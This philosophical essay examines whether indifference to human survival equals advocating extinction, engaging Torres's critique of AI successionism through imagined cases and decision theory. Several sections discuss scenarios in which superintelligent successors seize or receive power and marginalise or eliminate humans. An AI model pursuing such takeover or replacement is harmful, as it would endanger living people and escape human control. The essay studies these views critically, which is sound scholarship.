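# Is indifference to human survival morally equivalent to advocating human extinction?

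## What counts as extinction, indifference and advocacy

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the species *Homo sapiens*. Most philosophical writing on the subject is about whether it would be bad, and why. Enhanced humans, uploaded minds (human minds transferred from brains to computers) or artificial minds might one day outlast or replace the species. Some people hold that once such successors exist, it no longer matters whether humans survive. The philosopher Émile P. Torres calls this position "extinction neutralism" and argues that in practice it amounts to favouring extinction.

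Suppose Ruth hopes that artificial minds will lead long and happy lives a few centuries from now. She has no preference about whether humans still live beside them, and she wishes nobody harm. Her colleague Paul shares her hope, but he thinks the world would be better without humans, and he gives talks urging people to bring about human extinction. According to the equating claim, Ruth's indifference to human survival is morally equivalent to Paul's advocacy. Whether this is true depends largely on what exactly Ruth is indifferent about.

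### Extinction of what, and in what sense

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes several outcomes that are all called "human extinction". Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, as the dodo did. Final extinction also requires that the species leave no successors. If genetic engineering produced a new posthuman species within a generation or two, and the remaining unmodified humans later died out, that would be terminal extinction without final extinction. The same would be true if people built a population of intelligent machines and then died out.

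Torres also describes normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. A machine that killed everyone and then made paperclips for the rest of time would be a successor in the bare sense of coming after us, so final extinction would not have occurred. Hardly anyone would call it a worthy heir. Ruth's indifference is therefore narrower than it sounds. It concerns terminal extinction only, and only where the successors are of the kind she hopes for. Final extinction would strike her as a disaster. (The vocabulary is not settled. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, "terminal extinction" already includes the condition that humans leave no successors.)

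Terminal extinction also has to meet a strict test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the biological definition, under which a species is extinct only when no living member remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not meet this test, nor would the collapse of civilisation, since scattered groups might survive without modern institutions. Even a population too small to sustain itself is not extinct until its last member dies.

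Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, the process by which the species ends, from being extinct, the state afterwards, and compares them to dying and being dead. Just as a person may dread a painful death but be indifferent to no longer existing, someone may be horrified by almost every route to extinction and yet see nothing bad in a world without humans. Torres thinks nearly everyone, including most people who favour extinction, agrees that going extinct would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Ruth can agree too, since she is indifferent only between the two end states and would care as much as anyone about a massacre on the way to one of them.

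"Humanity" is harder to define than "extinction". In the narrow sense, it means only *Homo sapiens*. Several prominent longtermists (who give the very long-term future great moral weight) use it in a broader sense that includes successors meeting some condition, such as a moral status comparable to ours. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the borderline question of whether humanity is extinct if no biological humans remain but computer emulations of humans keep running.

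The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, tests the narrow sense on three imagined cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild a population. In the second, a virus removes everybody's ability to reason, so human bodies live on without science, art or complex language. In the third, every human leads a wretched life. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three cases, but she expects many readers to feel that humanity is over, or at least that these outcomes are as troubling as extinction. That reaction suggests that people value what humans can do and enjoy, as well as the survival of the species.

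She recognizes that it also creates a difficulty. If humanity consists only of reason, culture and flourishing, then uploaded or artificial minds could carry it on with no humans left. Her own definition rules this out by requiring human bodies as well. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams: from the point of view of the cosmos, it may make no difference which species makes the discoveries, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

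| Has humanity ended if... | Narrow sense (*Homo sapiens* only) | Broad sense (with qualifying successors) | Finneron-Burns's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| a tiny remnant survives and cannot rebuild | No | No | Yes |
| all humans lose the ability to reason | No | No | Yes |
| all humans live in misery | No | No | Yes |
| flourishing uploads or artificial minds replace all humans | Yes | No | Yes |

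Only the last row is relevant to Ruth. If "human" is used in the broad sense that includes her artificial minds, then humanity survives in every future she hopes for, and she is not indifferent to its survival. The claim that indifference is morally equivalent to advocacy is interesting only if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, which is what it means from here on.

The same ambiguity can hide a serious disagreement. In May 2023 many prominent AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, released by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two people could both endorse it even if one wants *Homo sapiens* to continue and the other uses "human" in the broad sense and is working to create a posthuman species that will supplant *Homo sapiens*. Both would try to stop the paperclip machine. But they would disagree about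 a plan in which everyone alive uploads, no more biological children are born and the last human body dies a century later. The first person would see this as the extinction they had been trying to prevent, and the second as the outcome they had been working towards. As Torres remarks, agreement that "human extinction should be avoided" may be merely superficial. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) goes further and calls the sentence "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains which sense of extinction they have in mind, and whether they object to going extinct or to being extinct.

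### Attitudes to human survival

Two imagined futures help distinguish the possible attitudes. The successors flourish equally in both. In the first, called Beside, humans live on alongside them. In the second, called Without, there are no humans, and nobody suffered or died early to bring that about.

A person who wants humans to survive prefers Beside to Without and is inclined to act on that preference. A person who accepts the loss with regret has the same preference but is resigned to Without, perhaps because it looks unavoidable or because preventing it would require giving up too much. Ruth has no preference between the two futures, and Paul prefers Without.

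Accepting human extinction differs from being indifferent to it. Someone who accepts extinction still prefers the future in which humanity survives, just as someone who accepts a parent's death still prefers that the parent live. An indifferent person would not regret humanity's absence, so long as the successors were there. Indifference also differs from indecision. Ruth has considered the two futures and judges them equally good, whereas a person who has never thought about the matter, or cannot decide, has made no such judgement.

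Public descriptions of these positions often leave the holder's attitude toward extinction unclear. In a Vox definition quoted in Torres (2026), *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes AI successionists as people who regard artificial intelligence as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it, "Even if that means we go extinct." A person can say "even if" with regret or indifference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes some successionists as explicitly opposed to human torment and destruction but open to replacement by a digital species, and being "open to" replacement is equally compatible with acceptance and indifference. By contrast, Torres (2025), in *Call for Abstracts*, defines Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism as the normative view that artificial general intelligence or some other posthuman *ought* to replace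 our species, a view Ruth does not hold.

Torres's own usage varies. *Four Key Concepts* distinguishes a person who is indifferent to the species' survival from one who favours actively replacing it. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a popular essay Torres wrote for Truthdig, groups people who "aren't bothered" by human extinction with people who hope to bring it about, and treats them all as holding a pro-extinctionist ideology. Grouping them may be justified, but it needs an argument beyond the shared label.

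Preferences about successors should be treated separately from preferences about humans. Torres describes a two-step programme: create a posthuman species, then let it replace humanity. People who endorse only the first step and want humans to continue beside their successors hold the coexistence view, while those who endorse both steps hold the replacement view. Ruth endorses the first step but has no opinion about the second, so she holds neither view. Torres doubts that coexistence would last, and therefore doubts that Ruth's neutrality makes any practical difference.

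In sidelining, or disempowerment, humans survive but no longer control their collective future. Commentators regularly confuse this with replacement. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, contrasting a future in which scientists get the time to make superintelligent AI safe with one in which governments ban smarter-than-human AI forever. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Alexander to be advocating human disempowerment, while Torres reads him as a pro-extinctionist. The lines Torres quotes from the letter mention neither outcome. A person might object strongly to sidelining but very little to extinction by gradual decline, or the reverse, so their opinion on one is poor evidence of their opinion on the other.

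### What advocacy adds

An advocate of human extinction judges that it would be better than survival, and argues or works for it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Torres quotes, wrote of "cheerfully" concluding that humanity had entered its final century, and went on to suggest "how to help the process along." His offer to help makes this advocacy, since a person who hated the prospect could make the same forecast, and Moravec could have kept his cheerfulness private. Another clear case is the philosopher Derek Shiller's speculative argument, in a 2017 paper, that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives.

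The attitude and the act can also occur separately. Someone may privately wish humanity gone and never say so. An engineer may build humanity's replacements for the salary, with no view about whether they should replace anyone. Torres's term "pro-extinctionism", in its most common form, requires only the judgement that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, so it covers people who never voice that judgement. Comparing Ruth with a silent pro-extinctionist means comparing two states of mind, while comparing her with Paul means comparing a state of mind with a course of conduct. A state of mind affects the world only through what a person does or fails to do.

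Advocates of extinction also differ from one another. Torres reports that the philosopher David Benatar distinguishes "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, from "killing-extinction", and considers only the first permissible. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement likewise rejects any method that causes suffering or shortens lives. By contrast, the Gaia Liberation Front has urged radicals to release engineered pathogens until no one survives. Calling Ruth the moral equal of an advocate is therefore a much weaker charge if the advocate is Benatar than if it is the Gaia Liberation Front.

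### Three meanings of "morally equivalent"

The charge also depends on what is supposed to be equal. It could mean that indifference and advocacy have the same results, so that a world full of people like Ruth would end up in the same condition as a world full of people like Paul. It could mean that their conduct is equally wrong, so that what Ruth does or fails to do breaches her obligations as gravely as Paul's campaigning breaches his. Or it could mean that they are equally to blame, which depends on what each of them knew, wanted and could have done.

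How much harm an act causes, how wrong it is and how much blame the person deserves are separate questions. A bridge may fall with the same loss of life because an engineer neglected a crack or because a saboteur cut a cable, but few people would call the neglect as wrong as the sabotage. Now suppose two engineers each certify a cracked bridge. One saw the crack, and the other relied on a forged inspection report. Nobody should have certified either bridge, but the deceived engineer deserves little or no blame.

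An argument for one kind of equivalence does not establish the others. Torres argues that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world run by posthumans, and so classes views like Ruth's as pro-extinctionist. This claim is about results, so even if it is true, it does not settle whether Ruth acts as wrongly as Paul or is as much to blame.

### Three views of why extinction would be bad

The dispute stems from an older disagreement about how bad extinction itself is. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second destroys the whole human future. Torres classifies the possible positions by whether and how the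 last person's death changes how bad a catastrophe is.

On a no-further-loss view, the badness levels off once the last person has died, because extinction is bad only through the suffering and early deaths it involves. Torres leans towards this view and calls it the "equivalence view". It implies that nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose not to have children. On a further-loss view, the badness jumps when the last person dies, because being extinct is bad in itself or because of the future good it prevents. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took this view and thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. A pro-extinctionist holds that things improve once the last person has died, however terrible the dying was.

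Ruth holds a further-loss view about final extinction, since a universe with nobody in it would lack everything she hopes for. About terminal extinction with flourishing successors, she holds something close to a no-further-loss view: she would condemn the killing but sees no additional loss in the absence of humans. Torres suggests in a footnote that some further-loss views should count as pro-extinctionist once "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* alone. That is fair for someone who thinks the successors would make better use of the planet without us, but hasty for Ruth. The narrower definition shows only that she sees no further loss in the end of the species, which is not the same as seeing a gain. If it were, everyone with a no-further-loss view would be a pro-extinctionist too. The case against her has to rest instead on what would happen to humans in a world where people thought as she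 does.

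## The argument that indifference leads to extinction in practice

Torres first claimed, in Salon (2023), that longtermists, transhumanists and several related groups (which Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group under the acronym TESCREAL) do not ultimately care about terminal extinction, and would even welcome it in some scenarios as a sign of evolutionary progress. Indifference to extinction does little harm if extinction was never going to happen, so the argument also depends on a prediction that it will. In an April 2024 essay for Truthdig, Torres argued that superintelligent machines would take control for the same reason that humans, rather than chimpanzees, dominate the planet, and that humans would then end up on the margins or, more likely, disappear.

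In the June 2025 Truthdig article *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres called indifference to human survival "extinction neutralism" and argued that it is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice". Torres argued that humans in a posthuman world would be "both superfluous and burdensome", so their new rulers would have good reason to euthanise them.

In the autumn of 2026, Torres extended the forecast to people who are not indifferent to human survival. Some want to create successors and want humans to survive alongside them, a combination that Torres calls "totally implausible". AI companies hope to avoid catastrophe by making superintelligence "aligned", so that it pursues the goals its makers intend. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) argues that aligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction too if its goals came from the TESCREAL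 worldview.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the essays contain an argument with six premises.

1. Once people create successors more capable than humans, the successors will hold power over the world. *(Prediction)*
2. Humans will then be of no use to them. *(Prediction)*
3. Humans will go on using resources that the successors could put to other purposes. *(Prediction)*
4. Beings with power get rid of whatever is useless to them and costly to keep. *(Prediction, resting on a generalisation about motives)*
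5. An indifferent person supports the creation of these successors and would do nothing to protect humans from them. *(Claim about a person's conduct)*
6. Anyone who supports a course of events that will end in human extinction, and does nothing to prevent that end, in effect favours extinction. *(Moral claim)*

Therefore, an indifferent person in effect favours extinction.

Torres states the predictions openly but mostly just implies the claims about what an indifferent person would do and what that amounts to morally. Without those claims, no verdict on Ruth follows. In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres separates the descriptive belief that the future will be digital from the normative belief that it should be, and finds both in Silicon Valley. The same distinction applies to Torres's own argument, since a person could accept every prediction in it and still ask whether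 anyone has done anything wrong.

The argument also requires that the arrival of digital successors depends on what people do, but that human extinction is close to inevitable once they exist. These requirements are consistent, since a person can choose whether to jump off a roof but not whether to fall afterwards. Many people in Silicon Valley think the successors will arrive whatever anyone does. Torres disagrees, and urges people to resist the project as they would try to stop an approaching asteroid. If the successors' arrival is inevitable, Ruth's support makes no difference to whether humans die out. The argument depends heavily on what happens after they arrive, because supporting them is not the same as supporting extinction unless extinction is then close to inevitable.

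### From losing power to disappearing

The successors would not have to seize power, because people could give it to them. *AI 2040*, which Torres discusses, describes a future with superintelligence that its authors consider good, in which people willingly hand over all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" AIs. Many advocates' whole aim is to put more capable beings in charge.

That future also shows that losing power can be very different from going extinct. The AIs in it run the world and build a utopia for humans. Torres objects strongly to it because it sidelines humans, but everyone in it is still alive.

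Humans would not disappear just because they were useless to posthumans, who might have other reasons to keep them. Torres compares human survival in a posthuman world to the survival of the white rhino today, which is irrelevant to our economic, political and technological systems. The comparison illustrates uselessness well, but people pay for armed guards to protect white rhinos because they admire them or think they deserve to live. Torres also allows that some "legacy humans", a transhumanist term for unmodified people who persist into the posthuman era, might live in pens like zoo gorillas, or as pets. That would be grim, but it would not be terminal extinction. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that posthumans would get rid of humans altogether, not just treat them badly.

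How much of a burden humans would be depends on how much their successors have. In the visions Torres criticises, posthumans draw their energy from swarms of collectors around stars in many galaxies. Sustaining one inhabited planet would take a tiny fraction of that energy. A being intent on saving all the energy it could might still begrudge humans that fraction, and they would have nothing useful to offer in return.

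Torres's argument also applies to kind successors. The October 2026 essay on AI successionism adds that some technologists see ethical reasons for not continuing biological humanity, such as the sadness in human lives. A kind successor who agreed might try to talk people out of having children. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) describes a nearer danger. Utilitarians who work at AI companies might persuade governments that AI models matter morally, which would give governments a respectable-sounding reason to put human needs second. Saying that the successors would be good therefore doesn't answer Torres unless their goodness includes respect for the people already here and for their wish to continue.

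Extinction could also happen without anyone being removed by force. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, distinguishes two ways of replacing biological humans with digital beings: people could upload their own minds, or they could build autonomous AIs that were never human. If everyone chose to upload, the human species would end.

Torres thinks people who uploaded their minds would misunderstand what they were choosing. Software can be copied. If two copies of your mind were both you, and one of them died, you would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that selves, unlike programs, cannot be duplicated, so nobody can upload themselves. Enthusiasts who reject this reasoning expect to wake up in the computer. If Torres is right, they are promoting a future in which everyone dies, even though they want nobody to die.

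### What indifference contributes

Ruth hopes people will create artificial minds, but this hope is separate from her indifference. Suppose her sister Nora agrees that it would not matter whether humans survived alongside flourishing successors. But Nora thinks any successors we built would probably turn out badly, so she campaigns against building them. She is as indifferent as Ruth, but Torres's argument does not apply to her.

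Torres's forecast does apply to an engineer who wants humans to survive and is building superintelligence in the belief that they will. If the forecast is right, the engineer is helping to end the species, while Nora, who is indifferent, is not helping anyone end it. The forecast is therefore an argument against supporting the creation of successors, which people can do whether or not they are indifferent to human survival.

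Torres could reply that indifference matters later, when someone has to protect humans from the successors. People who care about the species' survival will try to write it into the law and the successors' goals, which indifferent people may not do. The point about alignment supports this reply somewhat. If successors faithfully carry out their makers' values, and the makers did not care whether humanity survived, the successors would not care either. This is a plausible way for indifference to lead to extinction, but it applies mainly to those who design the successors or govern their use, and much less to someone like Ruth, who does neither.

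Ruth would still do something to protect humans. Torres predicts euthanasia, but Ruth is against killing people. She has the ordinary reasons to demand that successors leave every living person alone, with enough food, land and energy to live on. She has no reason, however, to care whether there is a next generation. Protecting living people would also do much to preserve the species, but a population with too few births would still dwindle.

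Torres's own ethics make it harder for Torres to hold this against Ruth. Torres accepts a no-further-loss view "with some qualifications". Ruth would object to successors killing everyone for the same reasons as Torres. If people freely stopped having children, nothing about the result would be bad on the no-further-loss view, and Ruth would agree. Torres can criticise Ruth over this second case only by drawing on the qualifications, which include some sympathy for a further-loss view that Torres calls "humanism".

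### Coexistence as an aim

Torres objects that people who hold the coexistence view cannot have the coexistence they want. Even if that is true, they still want it. A couple who adopt a tiger cub and expect it to live peacefully with their children are dangerously foolish, but they do not want the tiger to eat the children.

The couple's mistake is to take the cub home before finding out whether tigers can live with children. Creating successors in the hope of coexistence risks the same mistake. Once in power, the successors would decide whether humans stay, and people may be unable to reverse the decision to create them. Anyone who cares about human survival therefore has reason to wait until there are good grounds for expecting humans to last alongside successors. Creating them first and hoping for the best would be a bad plan even if the chance of extinction were far lower than Torres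 believes.

A more careful version of the view permits creating successors only if humans would probably survive. Torres's argument gives no reason to reject this version. People who take the condition seriously will have to join Torres in opposing the creation of successors only if Torres is right about how successors would behave, because the condition would then never be met.

Defenders of coexistence also need to say what they would count as success. Keeping a few humans in a zoo would preserve the species, but presumably they would not count that. The future in *AI 2040* is harder to classify, because people in it live well but control nothing. Torres would not accept it, since Torres's April 2024 Truthdig essay reserves the name "humanists" for those who oppose any posthuman being "replacing or marginalizing" humans within the next few centuries or millennia.

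The time limit in that definition matters because Torres grants that the species will eventually disappear. If humans lived happily beside their successors for fifty thousand years and then dwindled away, it would be odd to say that coexistence had failed. Torres predicts that humans would not last for "more than a brief moment". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long they would last.

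The view is hardest to hold consistently for people who also think resources should always go to whoever produces the most value with them. If artificial minds could get more happiness out of each unit of energy than humans can, this principle favours replacing humans with them, as Derek Shiller openly argues. People who accept the principle and still want humans to continue have conflicting commitments, and Torres is right to press them on it. People who think humans are entitled to a share of the planet, whether or not they make the best use of it, don't have this conflict.

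### From the same result to the same moral standing

If all the predictions are true and Ruth would do nothing, she and Paul support futures that end in the same way. Torres claims no more than this by saying "in practice". But the same essay describes the TESCREAL movements as "no less set on eliminating our species" than the efilists, a fringe group who want all sentient life to end. Being set on something means aiming at it, and predicting what a view would lead to cannot show what its holders aim at. The description may fit people who openly call for humanity's replacement, but it does not fit the neutralists, whom Torres distinguishes from them a few paragraphs later.

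Even if indifference and advocacy have the same result, a further premise is needed to show that they are morally equivalent. One candidate is the principle that only expected results determine how wrong an action is. Under that principle, Paul's and Ruth's conduct should be judged by how much each of them changes the probability of extinction. Suppose Paul's talks raise it by one in a million. If Ruth keeps her hopes to herself, she doesn't raise it at all, and her conduct is better than his. If she is a leading engineer whose work raises it by one in a thousand, her conduct is a thousand times worse than his. They would be equally wrong only if they happened to change the probability by the same amount.

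Another candidate is the principle that people are as responsible for what they foresee as for what they intend. It would link Ruth to the outcome more directly, and it comes up as soon as she defends herself.

### Wanting, foreseeing and being warned

Ruth can object that wanting something does not mean wanting everything it leads to. A patient who wants chemotherapy does not want to lose her hair, even if she knows she will. One way to find out whether people want a consequence is to ask how they would react if it did not happen. If Paul learned that humans were going to thrive beside the successors, he would be disappointed and would look for another way to end the species. Ruth would carry on as before, and a supporter of coexistence would be relieved.

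Torres's defenders can grant all this and reply that people are responsible for the foreseeable results of their actions, even results they don't want. A factory owner who knows that his waste is poisoning a river cannot excuse himself by saying that he only wanted to make paint. Ruth may never have thought about what artificial minds would do with humans, but she can no longer say that once she has read Torres's warning.

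This reply is correct, but it shows at most that Ruth would share responsibility for extinction, whereas Torres concluded that she in effect favours it. Whether sharing responsibility for extinction is as bad as aiming at it remains open.

A warning also does not make its own prediction true, or even likely. In his open letter to Steven Pinker, Scott Alexander warns that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would leave humanity in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". If hearing a warning were enough to make someone responsible for the result, Torres would now be responsible for that outcome. A warning does give people a reason to look into the matter. Ruth can fairly be asked why if she looks into it, finds the forecast convincing and changes nothing. But if she examines the evidence honestly and concludes that humans would probably last, she has responded to the warning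 as she should, even if she turns out to be wrong.

### Accepting a risk

Torres's reasoning also seems to make everyone who accepts a risk guilty of favouring the harm. Governments build motorways knowing that people will die on them, but few people would say that those governments favour road deaths.

The natural reply is that extinction is vastly worse than a road accident and, if Torres is right, almost certain to follow. Torres's essays also suggest a difference in consent. Drivers choose to use the motorway and benefit from it, but Torres says almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want posthumans to take over.

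These differences matter even at much lower probabilities than Torres has in mind. A one per cent chance that successors would kill everyone alive amounts to 83 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Imposing that risk on people who had not agreed to it would be extremely reckless, but recklessness is a different fault from wanting people dead. Driving drunk is worse on a crowded road than on an empty one, but in both cases the driver hopes to get home without hitting anybody.

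Likelihood affects the comparison more than size does. The closer a result is to certain, the harder it is to describe someone as merely taking a risk. A man who blows up an aeroplane to collect insurance on its cargo may have nothing against the passengers, but he can hardly say he was gambling with their lives. Ruth would be much closer to this man than to the transport minister if she shared Torres's near-certainty and still worked to create successors, but not if she reasonably put the chance of extinction at one per cent. Her moral standing depends partly on the probability she accepts and on whether she has good grounds for it.

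### The label

Many of the people Torres describes as pro-extinctionists deny that their plans would end the species. One example is effective accelerationism, a movement for building superintelligence as quickly as possible. Torres's April 2024 essay reports that the movement's newsletter once answered "No" to the question of whether it wanted to get rid of humans, and named human flourishing as a core value. Torres suspects that this was marketing, since another issue described the ideology as not "human-centric". That may be true, but plenty of people could give the same answer sincerely, and calling them pro-extinctionists would misrepresent what they want. It would also conflict with Torres's own academic definition, which requires the judgement that extinction would be better.

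In Torres's defence, the label "pro-extinctionist" might apply to worldviews rather than people and classify them by where they lead, just as we call a diet fattening whatever the dieter hopes. Torres describes the longtermist Toby Ord in roughly this way, as someone who does not endorse terminal extinction but promotes a worldview in which humans would almost certainly die out. If that forecast is right, this is a fair criticism of the worldview. But "pro-" ordinarily describes what someone favours, and most readers will take it that way. Torres reasonably complains that longtermists mislead the public by using "human extinction" in an unusual sense, and calling people pro-extinctionists when they want humans to survive is misleading for the same reason.

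Ozy Brennan similarly complains in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres treats several distinct views as a single ideology. Brennan adds that Torres's case for the danger of that ideology relies heavily on its members' fondness for wild thought experiments, and on what these might imply about how to act. This second criticism applies less to the practical argument, which starts from a prediction about power and resources. The first applies fully, because a coexistence supporter, a neutralist and an outright advocate of replacement may all expect posthumans to run the world, but they disagree about whether humans should be in it.

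In October 2026 Elon Musk called humanity a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, comparing it to the small program that starts a computer's operating system. Torres reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the remark at least "a concession to have us replaced", even if Musk was not advocating that AI kill everyone. Conceding replacement means accepting it, which a person can do without favouring it.

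### Neutral principles and partial people

An argument much like Torres's can be turned against people who want to defend humanity. Suppose a woman opposes replacing humans with machines but does not claim that humans are objectively better. She thinks everyone may stand up for their own kind and pursue their own goals without having to justify them from a neutral point of view. A critic replies that her principle leads to replacement anyway, because it also allows developers to build powerful AIs and allows those AIs to pursue their own goals, which could include taking over. She might respond by saying what makes a world valuable, but artificial minds might turn out to have more of it, and her own standard would then favour replacing humans.

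The second part of this reply is a real difficulty for the defender of humanity, though it depends on what she says she values. If she values the continuation of human life itself, artificial minds cannot have more of it. The first part, like Torres's argument, starts from a view that does not recommend succession, adds a prediction about what others will do, and concludes that humans will lose out. If an argument of this form were enough to show that Ruth favours extinction, it would show that the defender of humanity favours it too, which is absurd.

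It is absurd because she would use her vote, money and voice to stop the developers. Her principle allows them to pursue their goals, but it also allows her to stop them. Ruth accepts no such principle and feels no such loyalty, so it is much less clear what she would do if the survival of the species depended on her.

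## What an indifferent person would choose

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, uses a person's ranking of outcomes to work out what they would choose. Ruth ranks two futures equally: Beside (H), which has both successors and humans, and Without (R), which has only successors.

### The small bonus

Assume that Ruth's preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, she considers at least one at least as good as the other. They are transitive if, whenever she considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she considers X at least as good as Z. Now add to R any improvement b that she cares about, however small, such as one more pleasant afternoon for one artificial mind, and call the improved future R+b.

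1. Ruth prefers neither H nor R, so by completeness she considers each at least as good as the other.
2. She prefers R+b to R, because the extra afternoon is the only difference between them.
3. Suppose she did not prefer R+b to H. By completeness, she would then consider H at least as good as R+b.
4. She considers R at least as good as H, so by transitivity she would consider R at least as good as R+b.
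5. This contradicts step 2, so she must prefer R+b to H.

Ruth would therefore give up the entire human future for one artificial mind's pleasant afternoon. This is less damning than it sounds, because the same argument works with H and R exchanged: she would just as readily give up R for a version of H with an extra pleasant afternoon in it. Her choice depends on whatever else differs between the two futures, and in practice there will always be some other difference.

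A bonus on the side of R is easy to imagine. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could get far more wellbeing than humans out of the same resources, because they could live on fewer resources, think faster and feel more intense pleasure. It compares giving such minds all the world's resources with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. If only total wellbeing matters, the second policy is about 99.99% as good as the first. If Ruth has no other concerns, that 0.01% difference is enough for her to choose the first policy, which leaves humans nothing.

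### Weights and costs

Let w measure how much a person cares about the long-run survival of the species, in units of the successors' wellbeing. Let c be the wellbeing the successors would lose by keeping humans minus what they would lose by removing them, so c is negative if removal would lose them more. A person chooses H if w is greater than c, chooses R if w is less than c, and doesn't mind which if they are equal. The figures in brackets are w − c, the advantage of H over R in that person's view.

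| Attitude to human survival | Keeping humans costs 4 | Keeping humans costs nothing | Removing humans costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour (w = 10) | H (+6) | H (+10) | H (+14) |
| Mildly in favour (w = 2) | R (−2) | H (+2) | H (+6) |
| Indifferent, like Ruth (w = 0) | R (−4) | Either (0) | H (+4) |
| Against, like Paul (w = −10) | R (−14) | R (−10) | R (−6) |

Torres is right that Ruth and Paul make the same choice when keeping humans requires a large sacrifice. But the mild supporter of human survival also makes that choice, even though she would be sorry to see humans go. People can therefore refuse the same sacrifice and still disagree about whether they want humans to survive.

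When removing humans means giving up 4 units, Ruth keeps them and Paul removes them. Paul would give up as many as 10 units to be rid of them. If it took 15, he would leave humans alone too, though he would resent it.

Even where Ruth and Paul choose alike, her mind would be much easier to change than his. Suppose supporters of human survival offered 5 units to anyone who agreed to keep humans when doing so costs 4. Ruth would accept because she would come out 1 unit ahead, but Paul would refuse because he would still be 9 units behind. Ruth would agree to keep humans for any payment above the cost of doing so, while Paul would always need 10 units more than she would.

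Torres forecasts that humans would be a burden to posthumans, which would put the real world in the first column. If that is right, and nobody else takes on the burden, then indifference and advocacy lead to the same choice between H and R. They don't if keeping humans is no burden, or if getting rid of them is a greater one.

### People who are already alive

While people are alive, by far the worst effect of removing humans is the harm to them, which Ruth counts in full even though her w is zero. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005) distinguishes "subtracting" a person from the population, which means not bringing into existence someone who would otherwise have existed, from killing a person who already exists. Ruth's neutrality extends at most to subtraction. Killing 8.3 billion people would do far more harm than anything in the table, and no small bonus would come close to outweighing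 that harm.

Whether a very large bonus could outweigh it depends on the rest of Ruth's ethics. As *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out, simple utilitarianism implies that once minds exist that benefit much more from resources than we do, we should hand over everything and "let humanity perish" if we are no longer useful. Many other moral theories forbid taking people's possessions to benefit someone else, let alone taking their lives. Ruth could hold either kind of view, so living people couldn't judge how safe they would be with her just from knowing that she is indifferent to the survival of the species.

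Ruth's indifference matters more when extinction would be slow and harm nobody. In one such case, so few people want children that humans will die out within a few centuries. Parliament votes on whether to spend a small part of the successors' income on encouraging larger families. Ruth votes against it to save the money, and Paul also votes against it. The next bill would spend the same sum on discouraging people from having any children. Ruth votes against that too, but Paul votes for it.

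### When neither future is better

The derivation fails at its first step if a person has no preference between H and R but does not rank them equally. Ruth's brother Tom, for example, thinks a world with humans would preserve something old and irreplaceable, while a world without them would leave the successors free to make their own history. He can't say which matters more, and he still can't after hearing that R would contain one more pleasant afternoon.

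The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Its main example, from Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be, so the two careers are not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

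This test runs the small-bonus derivation in reverse. If Ruth ranks the futures equally, a small bonus must settle her choice. It doesn't settle Tom's, so he doesn't rank them equally. Anyone who claims to be indifferent to human survival can apply the test to themselves, and some will find they are more like Tom. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes attitudes like Tom's as insensitive to "mild sweetening" and notes that they may feel like "tortured ambivalence", which Ruth doesn't feel.

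Tom's attitude can be represented by a range of numbers, though not by a single one. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) explains the method: list every complete ranking that is compatible with a person's preferences, and say that the person prefers an option only if all the rankings favor it. Suppose Tom's weight on human survival runs from −5 to +5. If keeping humans means losing 4 units of other value, the advantage of H runs from −9 to +1, and he has no preference. If it means losing 6, the advantage runs from −11 to −1, and he prefers R. Tom therefore prefers to give up human survival only when keeping it would mean losing more than 5 units.

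Below that price, Tom still has to choose, and theories of rational choice differ on what he may do. On one theory, an option is justified only if it is at least as good as every alternative, so Tom cannot justify either choice. A more permissive theory requires only that no alternative be better, so he may either keep humans or let them go. Incommensurability therefore allows Tom to choose differently from Ruth but doesn't require it.

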